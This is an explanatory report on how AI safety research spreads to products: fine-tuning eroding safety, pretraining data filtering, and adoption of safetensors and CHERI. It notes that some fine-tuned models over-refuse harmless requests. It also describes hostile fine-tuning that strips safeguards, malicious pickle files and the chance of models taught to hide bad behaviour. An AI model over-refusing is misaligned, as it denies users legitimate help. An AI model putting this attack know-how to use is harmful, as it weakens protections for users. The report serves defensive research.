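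De Souza and colleagues found that American science raised productivity by up to 1.8% in countries outside the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and by at most about 0.7% in its longstanding members. This international evidence seems to count against absorptive capacity being decisive, because if it were, countries that do a lot of research should gain the most.

De Souza and colleagues think poorer countries benefited largely by importing machinery, medicines and software that had the research built in. A farmer can use an improved tractor without understanding the engineering. These countries also had fewer old systems to replace, as when countries without landlines went straight to mobile phones.

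The two findings are compatible if absorptive capacity matters for ideas and much less for products. Economists call knowledge embodied when it is built into something, such as a machine or a trained person. An AI model with safer weights and a software library with a safe default are both embodied knowledge, so an app maker with no research staff can use them even though it can't use a paper that describes the same method.

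Frontier AI developers are different because they do a lot of research themselves. Arora and colleagues mention AI as an exception to the decline of corporate science. Companies wrote 10% of the papers at one of the field's main conferences in 2004 and 30% in 2016. Arora and colleagues also found that companies at the technological frontier gained more from trained people than other companies did. A developer like DeepSeek or OpenAI is therefore much more likely to use a safety paper than the average result for established companies would suggest.

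### Secret laboratories with local benefits

Knowledge can spread even when nobody publishes it. In the 1940s and 1950s, the US government set up national laboratories, some of which did secret nuclear research. In *Knowledge Spillovers and Local Outcomes*, Helper, Makan and Shoag (2026) compared the counties that got a laboratory with runners-up identified from archives. Officials had chosen the sites mostly for security and political reasons, so the winning counties were not simply the most inventive.

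Inventors who lived near a laboratory but did not work there began patenting much more. Their patents shifted towards the laboratory's fields and cited its patents more often. Wages rose for existing residents who stayed in the county, especially those with a college education. Children who were at school when the laboratory arrived went on to get more education.

Some of these gains may have come from government spending in the area, which can raise household incomes, for instance, without anyone learning anything from the research. The shift in what local inventors worked on is better evidence that knowledge spread beyond the laboratories.

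This is mildly reassuring about AI companies that keep their safety research secret, because their engineers will still change jobs and talk to people at other companies. But the researchers measured gains close to the laboratories. If safety knowledge spreads the same way, it will mostly reach other companies in places like San Francisco, and a hospital software company in Nairobi may have to wait until somebody builds the knowledge into a product.

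### How far the results apply to AI safety

Research of many kinds produces benefits that its funders cannot collect, and safety research probably does too, since there is no obvious reason for it to be different. The size of the benefit is harder to infer from these studies, because they measure patents, sales and productivity, not accidents prevented.

A successful safety method could look like a failure by these measures. Suppose the maker of a medical transcription app spends $1 million a year on a method that prevents $5 million of harm to patients, but hospitals will not pay more for the safer app. Society is $4 million better off, but a study of company productivity would record a loss because the company's costs have risen and its sales have not. If a method prevented a catastrophe, the harm avoided would not appear in the figures.

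Other differences make the economists' estimates too optimistic for safety. Companies adopt most inventions to make money, so the data fit Constitutional AI better than they fit a method with a high safety tax, such as CaMeL. A multiple such as Lucking and colleagues' four-to-one ratio therefore cannot be applied directly to a safety budget.

The productivity gains from American public research took around a decade to appear, whereas the AI takeoff in Gan's baseline scenario lasts 18 months. A funder who expects very powerful AI within five years should give little weight to benefits that take ten years to arrive.

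AI research seems to spread faster than the research in these studies. DeepSeek named Constitutional AI as an influence two years after Anthropic published it, and Google described a Chrome safeguard inspired by CaMeL in the same year the design appeared. But these are early uses by companies with large research teams. The economists measured effects across whole industries and countries, which take longer to appear in any field.

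### What published papers can achieve alone

A published safety paper can influence developers that train their own models and employ people who can evaluate and reproduce the work. There are few such developers, but many other companies depend on their models. Other researchers can also build on the paper. This indirect effect could be large, since much of the benefit in the NIH study appeared in fields the funder had not intended, but it is likely to be slow.

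Most of the thousands of companies that adapt or embed someone else's model will probably benefit from a paper only after an upstream developer or a toolmaker has acted on it. The argument that safer designs spread widely therefore depends heavily on a few organisations in the middle of the supply chain finding those designs worth adopting.

AI agents could provide some of the absorptive capacity that app makers lack, but someone at the company would still have to care enough about the problem to ask an agent for help.

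A funder who wants safety research to reach products should probably pay for fewer papers and more of the work that follows them. For example, a grant could pay an engineer to add a new method to software that developers already use. The data on established companies most strongly support training PhD students, but that spending is also the hardest to keep aimed at safety. The extra patents in the 2023 study show that trained people helped companies invent things of every kind, and a student who uses a safety grant to learn how models work may spend the next ten years making them more capable.

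## Whether built-in safety survives when others modify and deploy a model

Most app makers will receive safety research only as part of a model or a tool, so the value of that research depends on what happens to the model or tool afterwards. Some engineers doubt that anyone can deliver safety this way. They think safety depends on both the system and the setting where it is used, so an upstream developer can't fully ensure it before release.

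### Safety as a property of the whole system

Jeffrey Snover, a retired engineer from Microsoft and Google, argues in *AI Safety Is a Category Error* that systems can be safe or unsafe but their components cannot. He compares an AI model to a hard disk. A hospital that keeps its only copy of patients' records on one disk has an unsafe system, and copying the records to the same kind of disk in three distant places makes the system much safer. An app that can only answer "hot dog" or "not hot dog" is safe however capable its model is, but the same model could be dangerous if it recommended diagnoses in a rural emergency room with no doctor to check them.

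Other industries already divide responsibility this way. Airlines run their own safety departments although they don't build aircraft. In 2011, American regulators issued guidance telling banks to manage the risks of the financial models they use, including models they buy. Some posters on AI safety forums similarly argue that every organisation deploying AI needs somebody who understands its risks, because the model's developer can't see that organisation's data, users or poor practices.

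McDermid and colleagues add a warning from traditional safety engineering about common mode failures, in which several systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they share a software design. For example, if a company uses one copy of a model to write answers and another to check them, both may miss the same problem.

This is a good argument against relying only on certifying a model as safe, but a weaker one against upstream research. Engineers can design systems to tolerate disk failures because manufacturers publish failure rates. Snover points out that AI models come with no comparable figures. Producing them is a task for foundational research, and Snover calls it the most important unsolved problem in the field.

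Some properties of a component also stay with it wherever it is used. A disk that fails half as often is more reliable in any hospital, and a model that never learned how to make a pathogen more dangerous starts without that knowledge in every product. Even the forum argument has an exception for weapons of mass casualty, where upstream safeguards have to provide most of the protection because no hospital or bank could undo the harm afterwards.

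### What ordinary fine-tuning does to safety

Downstream developers often weaken a model's safety without meaning to. In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned each of five open models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 9 billion parameters, on four harmless tasks: sorting news articles by topic, judging whether film reviews were positive, deciding whether one sentence followed from another, and answering yes-or-no questions. Each run used 9,000 examples. They then sent the models harmful requests from three standard collections, and a separate model judged the answers.

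The average attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer) rose from 32.2% to 39.9%. Individual results varied a lot. Training the smallest model to sort news raised its rate from 41% to 60%, while training Llama-3-8B to answer yes-or-no questions lowered its rate from about 37% to 34%.

The rates also depend heavily on the judge. For one of the five models, the main judge labelled 43% of answers harmful after fine-tuning. A second judge labelled only 80 of a sample of 2,400 answers from that model harmful, or about 3%. Both judges rated the model less safe after fine-tuning, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. *NeST* (2026) reports a similar average increase across ten downstream models, from 44.5% to 53.8%.

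One explanation is that safety training usually comes late and doesn't go very deep. According to *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), this training uses comparatively little data and often changes a model's weights only modestly, so later training for an unrelated task can overwrite it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, describes a related view that safety fine-tuning is a "wrapper" that suppresses abilities without removing them.

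Later training doesn't always undo earlier safety training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports on agents trained first for safety and then for helpfulness. The safety gains largely persisted, and the second round of training changed the agents much less than the first. A downstream developer therefore has to test whether a model's safety has survived.

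These results also complicate the economic models. In practice, fine-tuning may leave a firm that does no safety training of its own with less safety than the provider supplied, whereas in Tsoy's model the firm keeps all of it.

### Modified models that people have published

Researchers choose the tasks in these experiments, so the results may not resemble what developers do in practice. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested modified models that others had published on Hugging Face. They focused on derivatives of two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, and compared each derivative with the official version of its base model. They used 15 benchmarks with about 12,500 prompts, covering harmful requests, help with hacking, refusals of harmless requests, and general ability.

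On a safety scale from 0 to 100, the eight models in the Llama group scored an average of 4.9 points lower than the official version. But one of the eight is the Llama model before safety training, which the official version was built from, so it is not a derivative. Without it, the average loss is about 3.1 points, and the other seven range from a loss of 14.2 points to a gain of 6.2.

The four Qwen derivatives gained an average of 0.7 points of safety, but their refusals of harmless requests rose by 20 percentage points. One of them gained 18.5 points of safety while its refusals of harmless requests rose by almost 30 percentage points. A model that refuses nearly everything will score well on safety, so a company that checked only the safety score could mistake a less useful model for a better one. Both groups also lost more than nine points of general ability, more than either lost in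 safety.

Han and Takahashi conclude that fine-tuning does systematic damage but does not cause "a uniform safety collapse". Their sample can't show how safe a typical derivative is, because they picked well-documented models from a population of thousands and deliberately included some whose makers had tried to weaken their refusals. Their finding is still a useful correction to the impression that any fine-tuning ruins a model's safety.

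### Repairing a model after fine-tuning

If safety training wears off, a developer can repeat it, but doing so after every update is expensive. SafeGene is a reusable alternative. Wang, Kou and colleagues compared a safe model with a less safe copy and stored the difference as a small set of extra weights. They kept these weights only for the layers (successive stages of the network) that reacted most strongly to harmful requests. A downstream developer attaches the weights to a fine-tuned model and adjusts one number per layer to set the strength of the correction.

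With SafeGene attached, the average attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 28.4%, below its level before fine-tuning. Accuracy on the four tasks stayed at about 90%.

*NeST* and *Safety Direction Adapter* describe similar repairs. Han and Takahashi extracted a patch once from each official model and applied it to the derivatives. The patch raised the Llama group's safety by an average of 8.5 points, more than the group had lost, with little change in general ability or in refusals of harmless requests. The trade-offs were sharper in the Qwen group. Han and Takahashi don't claim the patch would resist attackers who adapt to it.

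All three projects found that a correction prepared for one base model works on many of its derivatives. The benefits of upstream research can therefore spread even where the original safety training doesn't last.

SafeGene, however, only works between models with compatible architectures and needs some safety examples from the developer's own field. More than a quarter of harmful requests still succeeded, by the main judge's count. A repair also protects nobody until a downstream developer installs it, and the developers who need it most are probably those who never test their models after fine-tuning.

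### Safety training that lasts longer

Upstream developers can also try to make the original safety training more durable. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, suspected that safety training wears off fastest when its examples resemble the later task. They ranked 7,774 harmful prompts with safe answers by how similar a model's internal representations of them were to its representations of the later task's data. They then trained one version of Llama-2 on the 5,000 most similar examples and another on the 5,000 least similar, and fine-tuned both on an ordinary task.

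The table shows the share of harmful answers from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2. For the last row, the researchers also added safety examples to the later task's data, equal to 3% of that data's size.

| Safety training | Before fine-tuning | After training on general instructions | After training to summarise chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 most similar examples | 7.0% | 44.7% | 39.0% |
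| 5,000 least similar examples | 6.7% | 39.7% | 35.7% |
| All of the examples | 3.3% | 32.3% | 29.7% |
| 5,000 least similar, plus safety examples in the later task | 6.7% | 17.3% | 2.0% |

Safety training on dissimilar examples did last longer, but the advantage was only three to five points. The two sets of 5,000 must have shared at least 2,226 examples, and this overlap may have made the difference look smaller. The largest gap in the study was 10.3 points, in a 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to summarise chats. Part of that gap probably existed before fine-tuning, because the models trained on similar examples were already about six points more harmful on average.

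Using all the safety examples helped more than choosing the least similar ones. Mixing safety examples into the data for the later task helped most, but only the downstream developer, or a company that runs the fine-tuning for it, can do this.

An upstream developer also doesn't usually know what its customers will do with a model. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that companies offering fine-tuning as a service keep several versions of a model, each with different safety training, and give each customer the version whose training data least resembles the customer's own. They also recommend keeping the safety data private, because people could use it to defeat the training. This secrecy is a problem for funders who want published research to spread. A developer can publish its method without the data, but others would then have to build their own datasets.

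### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Another option is to keep dangerous knowledge out of pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, so that later safeguards have nothing to suppress. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026; first released in August 2025) tested this with knowledge related to biological threats, using harmless biology questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

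The filtering worked as follows:

1. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on sensitive biology.
2. Ordinary software searched every document in the training data for those terms. About 92% of documents contained too few of them to raise concern, and stayed in.
3. The researchers removed the remaining 8.4% from the main training data, including many harmless documents. For the final phase of training, they tried two approaches. A strict filter removed everything flagged, which was 9.4% of documents. A looser one used a second, small model to reread the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones, so it removed about 5%.
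4. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data.

Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training. The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered models on general tests but much worse on the biology questions. When they had to complete a sentence instead of choosing from a list, their biology scores were close to random guessing.

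Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text left those scores unchanged, while a leading safeguard added after training quickly stopped working. The filtered models also resisted deliberate attempts to add the missing knowledge. After 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, they still had much less of that knowledge than the unfiltered model, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens isn't very much in absolute terms.

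The filter did not stop a model from using information it was given. Filtered models did well when a question came with a scientific abstract containing the answer, which matters because many AI agents can search the web. A safeguard added after training helped with this problem, so the two methods complement each other, but none of the defences held when the researchers combined further training with supplied information.

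Filtering also seems to work much better for knowledge than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues think models learn precise scientific facts from a small share of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. Rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes needs no precise knowledge, and a model can learn it from almost any part of the training data.

In a later forum post, lead author O'Brien (2026) says that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and worries that the paper was too optimistic. In 2025, O'Brien had assumed that a model would add little for someone who could already find the relevant documents, but AI agents changed that view. O'Brien knows how to code, but still gets much more work done by having many agents run experiments around the clock.

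Companies have started to use the method. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot removed data about cyberattacks when it trained Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions, but still did better than its predecessor. The reduction was much smaller than in *Deep Ignorance*, perhaps because hacking overlaps heavily with the general coding skills that Moonshot wanted to keep.

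*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, provides some evidence that filtering becomes more effective in larger models. The filtered models also learned to refuse requests in the filtered area better than an unfiltered model did. But according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the most relevant evidence on scale comes from models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. A frontier model might also be able to work out some of the missing facts from general science, which tests on small models can't rule out.

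### Teaching safer behaviour during pretraining

Behaviour may need the opposite treatment, in which the model learns about harmful material along with reasons to avoid it. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. Another model had rewritten the harmful documents to explain why the behaviour they described was dangerous, and turned the worst into conversations in which an assistant refuses to help. Some versions of the training data also carried warning labels.

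The researchers introduced this material at the start of training, after 20% of it, after 60%, or not at all. Until then, the models trained only on safe documents. Straight after pretraining, the models trained only on safe documents were the least safe, which fits the idea that a model has to learn something about harm to avoid it. Introducing the material after 20% of training was among the best choices, both at this stage and after fine-tuning on maths problems. Introducing it at the start worked best with a method of generating text that used the warning labels to steer away from harmful answers.

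Few organisations can afford to repeat pretraining for the sake of safety, so Shang and colleagues looked for a way to copy the benefits of safety pretraining to an ordinary model. Their teacher was a small model that another team had pretrained for safety. The ordinary model, the student, generated answers to safety-related prompts, and the teacher corrected its choice of each token.

Later fine-tuning on maths raised the student's average attack success rate by 5.0 percentage points, compared with 11.6 points for the same model with only ordinary safety training. The student also scored 48% on tests of general ability, against 27% for its teacher. The method also worked on Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, although the teacher had only 1.7 billion and came from a different family.

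If this works at larger scales, it would strengthen the argument for outside funding. A public institute could pay once to pretrain a small, safe teacher, and any developer able to fine-tune a model could use it. The teacher's low score would matter less because nobody would have to use the teacher itself as a product.

The benefit may not extend to deliberate tampering. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from an earlier project on safety in pretraining, whose methods Sam and colleagues adopted, and found that these models did not consistently resist hostile fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Pretraining for safety may therefore help a careless app maker more than it hinders someone who wants a dangerous model.

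### How durable each kind of safety is

The most durable option depends on the danger and on who controls the finished product.

| Where the safety comes from | Effect of ordinary fine-tuning | Main weakness | Who has to maintain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training after pretraining | Often weakens it, but results vary widely | Later training can overwrite it | Everyone who modifies the model |
| Dangerous knowledge left out of pretraining | No change in the *Deep Ignorance* tests | The model can use information from elsewhere | Mainly the upstream developer |
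| Safer behaviour taught in pretraining | Weakens it less than safety added later | Doubtful against deliberate tampering | Mainly the upstream developer |
| The system around the model | No direct effect | People can leave it out or set it up badly | Whoever runs the product |

Controls in the surrounding system don't depend on the model's weights, so fine-tuning can't erase them. Snover's hot dog app would still have only two possible answers after any amount of retraining. CaMeL's protection also comes from ordinary software. But a developer who downloads a model's weights doesn't automatically get the surrounding software that the upstream company uses.

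Developers therefore have more options when customers use a model through a hosted service. They can monitor requests, update a filter for everyone at once, and add safety examples to a customer's fine-tuning data. They can't reliably do any of this after publishing the weights. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the filtering project, argues that suppressing knowledge after training is plausible only when people use a model exclusively through interfaces its developer monitors. What a developer leaves out of pretraining matters much more for open-weight models.

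Combining safeguards can help a lot if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a model answers 10% of dangerous requests and a separate filter misses 10% of dangerous answers. If the failures are independent, only 1% of dangerous requests get an answer past both. But if the filter runs on a copy of the same model and misses every dangerous answer the model gives, 10% still get through. An upstream developer that supplies both parts can test whether their failures overlap before release, but a customer who fine-tunes the model afterwards has to test again.

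## Whether developers adopt safer designs, from safetensors to CHERI

Controls outside a model's weights survive fine-tuning, but they protect only the people who install them. Researchers have studied the adoption of two such controls: safetensors, a file format for AI models, and CHERI, a design for computer processors. Each removes a class of security flaws instead of catching attacks one at a time. Safetensors became the standard way to share models on Hugging Face in less than four years. The US military's research agency began funding CHERI in 2010, and in 2026 most interested companies were still testing it.

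### How opening a model can run hidden code

To share a model, a developer saves its weights in a file. For years, AI developers usually used Python's pickle format, often without thinking about it, because the popular library PyTorch uses pickle internally. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the model, and the computer carries them out as it opens the file. An attacker can add other instructions, such as a command to delete everything on the machine.

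According to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, security specialists knew this flaw well, but many AI developers did not. The flaw matters most on sites like Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a model for strangers to download.

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022. A safetensors file begins with a short description of the name, type and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. Software that opens the file copies the numbers into memory. The format has no place for instructions or for the model's structure, so the developer has to get the structure from separate code, which can still be malicious if a stranger wrote it.

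Safetensors files also load faster. EleutherAI reports a speedup of about 100 times on an ordinary processor. Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI jointly arranged for a security firm, Trail of Bits, to examine the software. The firm found no critical flaw that would let a file run code, but it found some missing checks, which the developers added.

The work on safetensors was a small joint venture whose results anyone could use for free, like the three-member venture in the worked example. Hugging Face had a strong reason to pay its share, since a site full of infected models would soon lose its users. Safetensors is decent evidence that a company will fund and share safety work when it receives enough of the benefit.

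### Who converted their models

In *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025) examined 1,032 Hugging Face repositories, the pages that store a model and its history. All were older than safetensors and had last been changed in 2024. Adoption began six days after the format's release, but one person made the first three changes, which involved two models. That person had helped write safetensors and belonged to the organisations that owned both models, so the quick start is little evidence of how quickly other developers adopted the format.

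The researchers found 418 changes that added safetensors files. In 95.7% of them, the model's owner had accepted a file made by Hugging Face's automatic conversion tool. Anyone can run this tool on any public model. It makes a safetensors copy and sends the owner a request to add it, which the owner only has to approve.

Casey and colleagues collected more than 43,000 of these requests from across the site and found that owners had accepted 13.9% and left 83.5% open. The acceptance rate rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024.

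Some owners had good reasons to hesitate. In the few requests that led to a real discussion, developers wanted to check that the converted model still worked, and some reported corrupted files or worse performance. One developer argued that the point of safetensors lay "not so much in the 'precaution'" as in faster loading.

Converting a model to safetensors did not remove the danger either, because 98.7% of the converted repositories kept their old files, possibly to support older software. A user whose software opens the old file gets no protection. This is less serious than the percentage makes it look, though, because Hugging Face's widely used transformers library loads the safetensors file when both are present.

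The study's figures imply that about 400 of the 1,032 repositories had converted, which probably overstates how common conversion was among old models. Accepting a converted file counts as a change, so conversion alone could bring a neglected model into the sample, while unconverted neglected models stayed out.

The sample also leaves out every model created after safetensors appeared, and these now matter more. Developers usually save new models in whatever format their software uses by default. Hugging Face changed that default in stages. It first made its software able to read the new files, then waited for the security audit, then included safetensors when users installed the transformers library. It planned to save new models in the format only once enough users could open them.

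By April 2026 safetensors was the default format for distributing models on Hugging Face, according to the company's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). The company had handed the project to a neutral foundation and was working with PyTorch's developers to build the format into PyTorch. Many developers adopted a safer design without deciding to, because it came in a library they already used.

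### Vulnerable models in working software

A safe default for new files does little about the old ones that people still use. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, examined 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security scanner had flagged, mostly for problems such as unsafe file formats and hidden backdoors. They found 3,757 of these models in 5,040 public GitHub projects. They also found flagged models in 1,239 applications that run on Hugging Face.

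A mention in a project's code is not an attack, and the most-mentioned model is one that Hugging Face made for testing software. But the second most-mentioned model, which classifies text as positive or negative, is a real product component. It has more than 655,000 downloads and appears in 449 projects. Other developers had fine-tuned it into 24 new models, only four of which had moved to safetensors. The other 20 kept the old format, so an unsafe file format can pass to downstream models much as a flaw in the weights does.

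Nguyen and colleagues then analysed how 1,156 Python files used the flagged models. They found no sign that any project checked where a model came from or whether someone had tampered with it. In 533 places, the code loaded without protection a model flagged for an unsafe format. The loading function offered no safeguard in 272 of these places, and in the other 261 the programmer had omitted or disabled an available safeguard. Some of the 261 may be harmless, since the transformers library can select a safetensors file automatically.

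These projects illustrate Adler's point that a precaution protects nobody at developers that skip it. Many AI libraries use the same few functions to download and open models, so Nguyen and colleagues think that making those functions safer could protect projects across many libraries. This upstream work would mean persuading the functions' maintainers, which is much easier than persuading the owners of 5,040 projects.

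### How CHERI limits a pointer

CHERI deals with a much older problem. A computer's memory is like a row of numbered boxes, and programs find their data using pointers, which are box numbers. Suppose a program written in C, a common language for operating systems, sets aside boxes 1,000 to 1,099 for a user's name. If an attacker enters 120 characters and the program fails to check the length, an ordinary processor will write the last 20 into boxes 1,100 to 1,119. Those boxes may hold important data, such as who is an administrator. Errors of this kind make up around 70% of reported security vulnerabilities, according to the *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025), which the consultancy RSM wrote for UK Research and Innovation, a government research funder.

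CHERI replaces the plain box number with a "capability", which works as follows:

1. When the program sets aside memory, its pointer records the limits, here 1,000 to 1,099, and what the program may do there, such as read or write.
2. The processor checks every use of the pointer against those limits. The 101st character would go into box 1,100, so the processor blocks it.
3. The program can hand another part of itself a pointer with narrower limits but never wider ones. The processor keeps a hidden mark on each genuine pointer, so an attacker can't simply write a fake one.

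ETN's *CHERI voi olla tärkein tietoturvahanke vuosikymmeniin*, an article in the Finnish electronics press, says CHERI makes attacks that access memory outside set limits impossible, where other defences only make them unlikely. *Biting the CHERI bullet* (2025), a study of CHERI in defence, similarly contrasts it with earlier protections that depend on secrets or probability. The guarantee does not cover access within the limits, so a program can still write the wrong data to memory it is allowed to use.

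When CHERI blocks a memory error, the program usually stops, which is a problem if the program runs a power station. CHERI can also divide software into compartments, so that one part can fail without stopping the rest. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *CHERI adoption and diffusion research* (2024) describes the compartments as less mature than CHERI's memory protection.

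### What the British programme achieved

In 2019 the UK government launched Digital Security by Design, a programme to turn CHERI from university research into something companies could use. The government initially committed £70 million and expected industry to contribute at least £117 million.

The government's case rested mainly on a different market failure from the one Nelson and Arrow described. Chip makers would not build the hardware without software to run on it, and programmers would not write that software until the hardware existed. Most customers did not know about the risk, so they did not ask either group to solve it. In the worked example, a grant to the inventor is enough because developers will adopt the method once it exists. CHERI's inventors had already made their design openly available, but companies still had little reason to go first.

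The programme met most of its goals as a research project. Arm, whose processor designs are used in most of the world's phones, built a working prototype called Morello. The programme supported 54 master's and doctoral degrees and produced 209 publications. Industry contributed £238 million, about twice the target.

Adoption was much less impressive. When RSM finished its evaluation in July 2025, nobody could buy a finished product based on the technology, so it had not yet prevented any attacks on businesses. The programme aimed to have 200 companies assess the prototype favourably, but fewer than 200 took part.

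The original plan was for Arm to include CHERI in a standard processor design, which phone makers would then adopt. RSM judged this unlikely in the medium term because companies would have to update too much software. The programme found that moving software to CHERI usually means changing less than 0.1% of the code, but 0.1% of an operating system with 50 million lines is 50,000 lines. Developers would have to find those lines and then test everything again. CHERI would also take up space on the chip that phone makers could otherwise use for features customers ask for.

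Sources close to the programme also disagree about how ready the tools are. UKRI (2025) reports that the main programming tools are mature enough for early commercial use. The defence study, which followed 15 teams for 12 months, found problems with the tools and a "knowledge premium", meaning that teams had to learn a lot before they could use CHERI (summarised in the CHERI Alliance's *Unlocking the Future*). The teams' experience is probably the better guide for an ordinary company, which won't have CHERI's inventors nearby to help.

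Microsoft opened a cheaper route in September 2022 by publishing a version of CHERI for microcontrollers, the small processors inside devices such as sensors and medical equipment. The programme did not fund this work, but it then paid for test boards based on the design. At least three companies began preparing commercial processors.

Microsoft's involvement suggests that public spending encouraged private research here instead of replacing it, but the evidence is weak. RSM and UKRI agreed at the start that they could not find a suitable comparison group, so nobody knows what companies would have done without the programme. RSM also relied heavily on interviews with people who ran the programme or received its money.

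### CHERI in 2026

The government kept funding CHERI after the programme ended. DSIT's *Adoption of Cheri Technology II* (2025), an invitation to bid for a contract, says that the private sector still underinvests in memory safety and warns that progress so far could become outdated. DSIT's *CHERI technology for cyber security* (2025) puts total public spending at over £80 million and announces up to £3 million more for companies that make CHERI chips and up to £1.5 million for finding their first customers.

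PA Consulting runs the search for customers. *CHERI Secure by Design Managed Deployment Programme* (Ravishankar, 2026) describes four projects that were due to start in April 2026, including a controller that adjusts how much electricity devices use and a device that protects high-security workstations. The schedule runs to March 2030.

Ravishankar reports that suppliers respond well when several buyers commit together. If a chip costs £5 million to bring into production and its maker earns £5 on each one sold, the maker needs orders for a million chips to break even. An energy company that wants 200,000 can't justify the chip alone, but five such companies can. Buyers also decide faster when they have a deadline, such as a date by which they must replace old equipment anyway.

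Tech.eu's *SCI Semiconductor raises £5M to ramp up production of memory-safe chips* (2026) reports that SCI, a British company founded to commercialise CHERI, had made its first chips by September and had over £2 million in orders. It had also won £7.7 million in government contracts, so government was still a much bigger source of money than orders.

The CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026), from the technology's trade association, finds that most users are still evaluating CHERI, building prototypes or running early pilots. The assessment identifies these main barriers:

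- few chips in production
- programming tools that differ from one supplier to another
- too few people with the right skills
- incomplete standards and gaps in certification
- weak commercial demand

Finney (2026), in *CHERI Adoption Programme*, also points to a shortage of CHERI chips that can run Linux, the operating system on most servers, and of worked examples that buyers could copy. Many of these problems reinforce one another. A company won't train engineers for chips it can't buy, and chip makers hesitate to produce chips for customers who have no engineers to use them.

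### Why safetensors spread faster

The two designs faced very different conditions.

| Condition | Safetensors | CHERI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of switching | Convert a file and check that it works | Buy new chips, then adapt and retest software |
| Control of the default | Mostly Hugging Face | Spread among chip designers and makers of operating systems |
| Who must move together | A few library makers; old and new files can coexist | Chip makers, toolmakers, equipment makers, buyers and regulators |
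| What the user notices | Faster loading | Little at first; perhaps fewer security updates later |

Hugging Face's control of the default format was probably the main reason safetensors spread. The conversion tool had already made switching very easy, but most model owners ignored it. Hugging Face could make safetensors the default for new models because it ran both the site where people shared them and a library that many used to open them. No organisation has that much control over the adoption of CHERI. Arm comes closest, but its customers would have to want the feature, and phone owners wouldn't notice the memory errors it prevented.

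Safetensors was also easy to adopt because a repository can hold both a pickle file and a safetensors file, so developers didn't have to wait for everyone else to switch. But this left the unsafe pickle files in place, which is why almost every converted repository in Casey and colleagues' study still contained one.

Visible benefits can partly make up for high costs. According to DSIT's 2024 research, CHERI is likely to do best in new devices with no old software to adapt, and in long-lived industrial equipment, where needing fewer security updates would save substantial money. These buyers can put a figure on the benefit, unlike someone choosing a phone.

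### Which AI safety designs resemble them

Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data shares safetensors' main advantage, which is that one upstream developer can do it cheaply and everyone who builds on the model gets the result without having to choose it. But filtering gives customers no added benefit comparable to safetensors' faster loading, and it may remove something they wanted, as with Kimi K3.1 Pro's weaker hacking skills.

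Repairs such as SafeGene are more like the conversion tool's requests. They take little effort to apply, but each downstream developer has to decide to install them. If app makers behave like the owners of old models on Hugging Face, most won't install them. A funder could do more good by persuading a model host or a fine-tuning service to apply such repairs automatically.

CaMeL falls between safetensors and CHERI in ease of adoption. A company can adopt it in software without waiting for new chips, but its agents will complete fewer tasks. Protecting a chain of agents from several suppliers is harder because every supplier would have to keep untrusted data separate in a compatible way, which is a smaller version of CHERI's coordination problem. Adoption could be simpler for Microsoft's FIDES, since Microsoft controls the default settings and could make them safer.

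Scientist AI has the most in common with CHERI. It would need a new way of training, customers cannot easily see its safety benefit, and public money funds much of the early work. LawZero's plan to start with a guardrail for existing models resembles CHERI's move from phones to microcontrollers, where adoption costs less. CHERI's history suggests that LawZero will need committed customers as well as a working prototype. Weight-sparse transformers avoid most of this difficulty because they are research tools.

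The comparison with safetensors and CHERI works less well for judging whether a design is safe enough to adopt. Both protect against flaws that engineers understand. A tester can try to hide a command in a file or write past the end of a block of memory, and see whether the protection holds. No comparable test exists yet for deception by a model. When a file is converted to safetensors, software can also check that it contains the same numbers as the original, but nobody can fully list the ways a new training method changes a model.

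Safe defaults are riskier for AI behaviour than for file formats. Hugging Face's tool for converting pickle files to safetensors had to open them first, and in February 2024 the security company HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could use this to hijack the tool. Hugging Face could fix that kind of flaw once someone had pointed it out. But if a popular library made a safety-training method its default and the method taught models to hide bad behaviour, thousands of products could inherit the problem before anyone knew what to look for.
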